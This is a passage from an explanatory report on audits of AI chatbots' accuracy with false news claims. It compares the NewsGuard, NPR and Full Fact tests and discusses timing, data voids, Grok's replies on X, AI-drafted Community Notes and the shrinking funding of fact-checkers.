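Over the year, the chatbots gave users both more false answers and more true ones. NewsGuard's monthly report for June 2025 had combined 28 per cent false answers and 12 per cent non-answers into a "40 percent fail rate". By that measure, the chatbots improved over the year. Whether non-answers should count as failures depends on what the user does next. A non-answer is harmless if the user then goes to a reliable source, but not if they turn to search results full of the same falsehood.

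Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the change to companies' decisions to have chatbots answer more questions and to give them web access. Web access supplies links that users can check, but it also exposes chatbots to recent propaganda. The Tow Center found a similar trade-off in the paid versions of Perplexity and Grok, which gave both more correct and more incorrect answers than the free versions because they declined fewer questions.

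The form and language of a question also affect the answers. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports on a medical audit of five chatbots using 250 questions. Open-ended questions produced significantly more highly problematic answers than expected, and closed questions produced fewer. In 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in Mandarin and English on ten pro-China falsehoods and concluded that Mandarin speakers were far more likely to be exposed to Chinese false claims. NPR tested only in English, so its good result may not hold in other languages.

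Audits also give every question the same weight, even though users ask some questions far more often than others. Suppose a chatbot fails on nine of ten test questions, but people ask each of those nine 100 times a day and the tenth 10,000 times. It fails on 90 per cent of the test questions but on about 8 per cent of the questions people ask. Google raised this issue when it complained that NPR's questions were rare. The complaint is fair for the average user, but not for someone who has just seen a false story and wants to know if it is true.

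Audits also don't record what happens after the answer appears. The Tow Center counted a dead link as a fault whether or not anyone would have clicked on it, and in Li and Aral's experiment a bad link barely changed people's trust. A working link to a pink slime site may do a lot of harm, or none if the reader never looks at it, and a broken link under a correct answer may also do none. To measure the harm, researchers would have to track what real users believe or do after seeing an answer, and the companies hold most of that data.

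### Before and after the fact-check

The Full Fact trial and the NPR and NewsGuard test differ most in timing. Full Fact's reporters asked their questions when a claim was already spreading and their own article was not yet online. NPR and NewsGuard asked in July about stories that had started up to seven months earlier. By then, journalists had had time to publish corrections that a chatbot could find. The two groups also used different models and kinds of claim, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

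Full Fact's second round of questions tests the effect of timing more directly, because its reporters repeated each question after their article appeared. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now got it right. Grok also corrected itself about a fake picture of burning ambulances, and one Gemini model withdrew its claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Both cited Full Fact's articles. But two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real, and Grok withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

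Some of these corrections could be luck. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly on four days out of ten at random, it has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly the day after a wrong answer, without any new evidence. Asking the same questions about claims that nobody had checked in the meantime would show how much of the improvement is due to the fact-checks. The daily questions in Full Fact's benchmark can measure this random variation. Luck is a much less likely explanation when the new answer cites the new article, as it did for the ambulances.

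Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports similar results from a test in which researchers gave models curated evidence drawn from published fact-checks. The best result rose from 0.27 to 0.90 on macro F1, a score that weights each verdict label equally and has a maximum of 1. Models that searched the web cited PolitiFact more than any other source. The researchers concluded that the main limitation is access to the right information, not reasoning. But a model with access to PolitiFact's conclusion can simply copy it, as with the fact-checks that leaked into AVeriTeC.

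To serve its users, a chatbot should copy a good fact-check, but the copy doesn't give them a second opinion. Someone who reads Full Fact's article and then asks Grok, which cites the same article, has still consulted only one source.

A fact-check also helps only if the system can find it. In August 2025, Full Fact took screenshots from misleading videos it had already checked and searched for them with Google Lens, which identifies images. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information* reports that the AI summaries gave false or misleading descriptions of several, including videos that supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The software did not connect the images with the fact-checks already online.

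Until someone publishes a correction, the only pages about an invented story may come from the people who invented it. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes how propagandists from Russia, China and Iran exploit such gaps. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In an example from Full Fact, a Gemini model's answer correctly stated that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but included the claim that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. The links given for this claim worked and the pages supported it, but they were the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

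### Fact-checking on the platforms

On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Grok answers in public, so other users can see the reply and object to it, unlike in a private chat. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, describes how people turned to chatbots to check claims during India's four-day conflict with Pakistan and encountered more falsehoods. People most need fact-checks in the first hours of such an event, when chatbots can find the least information. Full Fact's trial gives reason for caution about relying on Grok, which made 23 of the 33 kinds of error recorded before publication, compared with nine for ChatGPT. However, the trial used the developer channel, and Grok's replies on X may differ.

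X also has Community Notes, short corrections that users write and attach to posts. A note becomes visible to everyone only when people who have tended to disagree in the past both rate it as helpful. Since 2025, X has let AI programs draft notes as well. Human ratings still decide which notes appear, but raters' judgement of sources matters more now because an AI program can produce notes with plausible links much faster than raters can open them. Raters can give good sources as a reason for finding a note helpful, but their rating does not show that they read the linked page or that the page supports the correction.

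Other platforms have moved away from professional fact-checkers. In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its independent fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with user-written notes modelled on X's. It kept the programme in other countries at the time. The programme had flagged the windmill meme in 2019.

In June 2025, Google announced that its search results would stop displaying information from ClaimReview, a markup that fact-checkers add to their articles so that software can read the claim and the verdict. Readers lost a sign that a claim had been fact-checked. The change affects chatbots less because they can still retrieve the articles and read the text.

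Losing the articles themselves would matter much more. Full Fact (2025) warned that fact-checking organisations were under unprecedented pressure and that many might not survive. Platforms had been paying some of them for work that AI companies' products now find and cite. If fewer organisations publish checks, more false claims will be online with nothing reliable for a chatbot to cite against them, as was the case when Full Fact first ran its tests.
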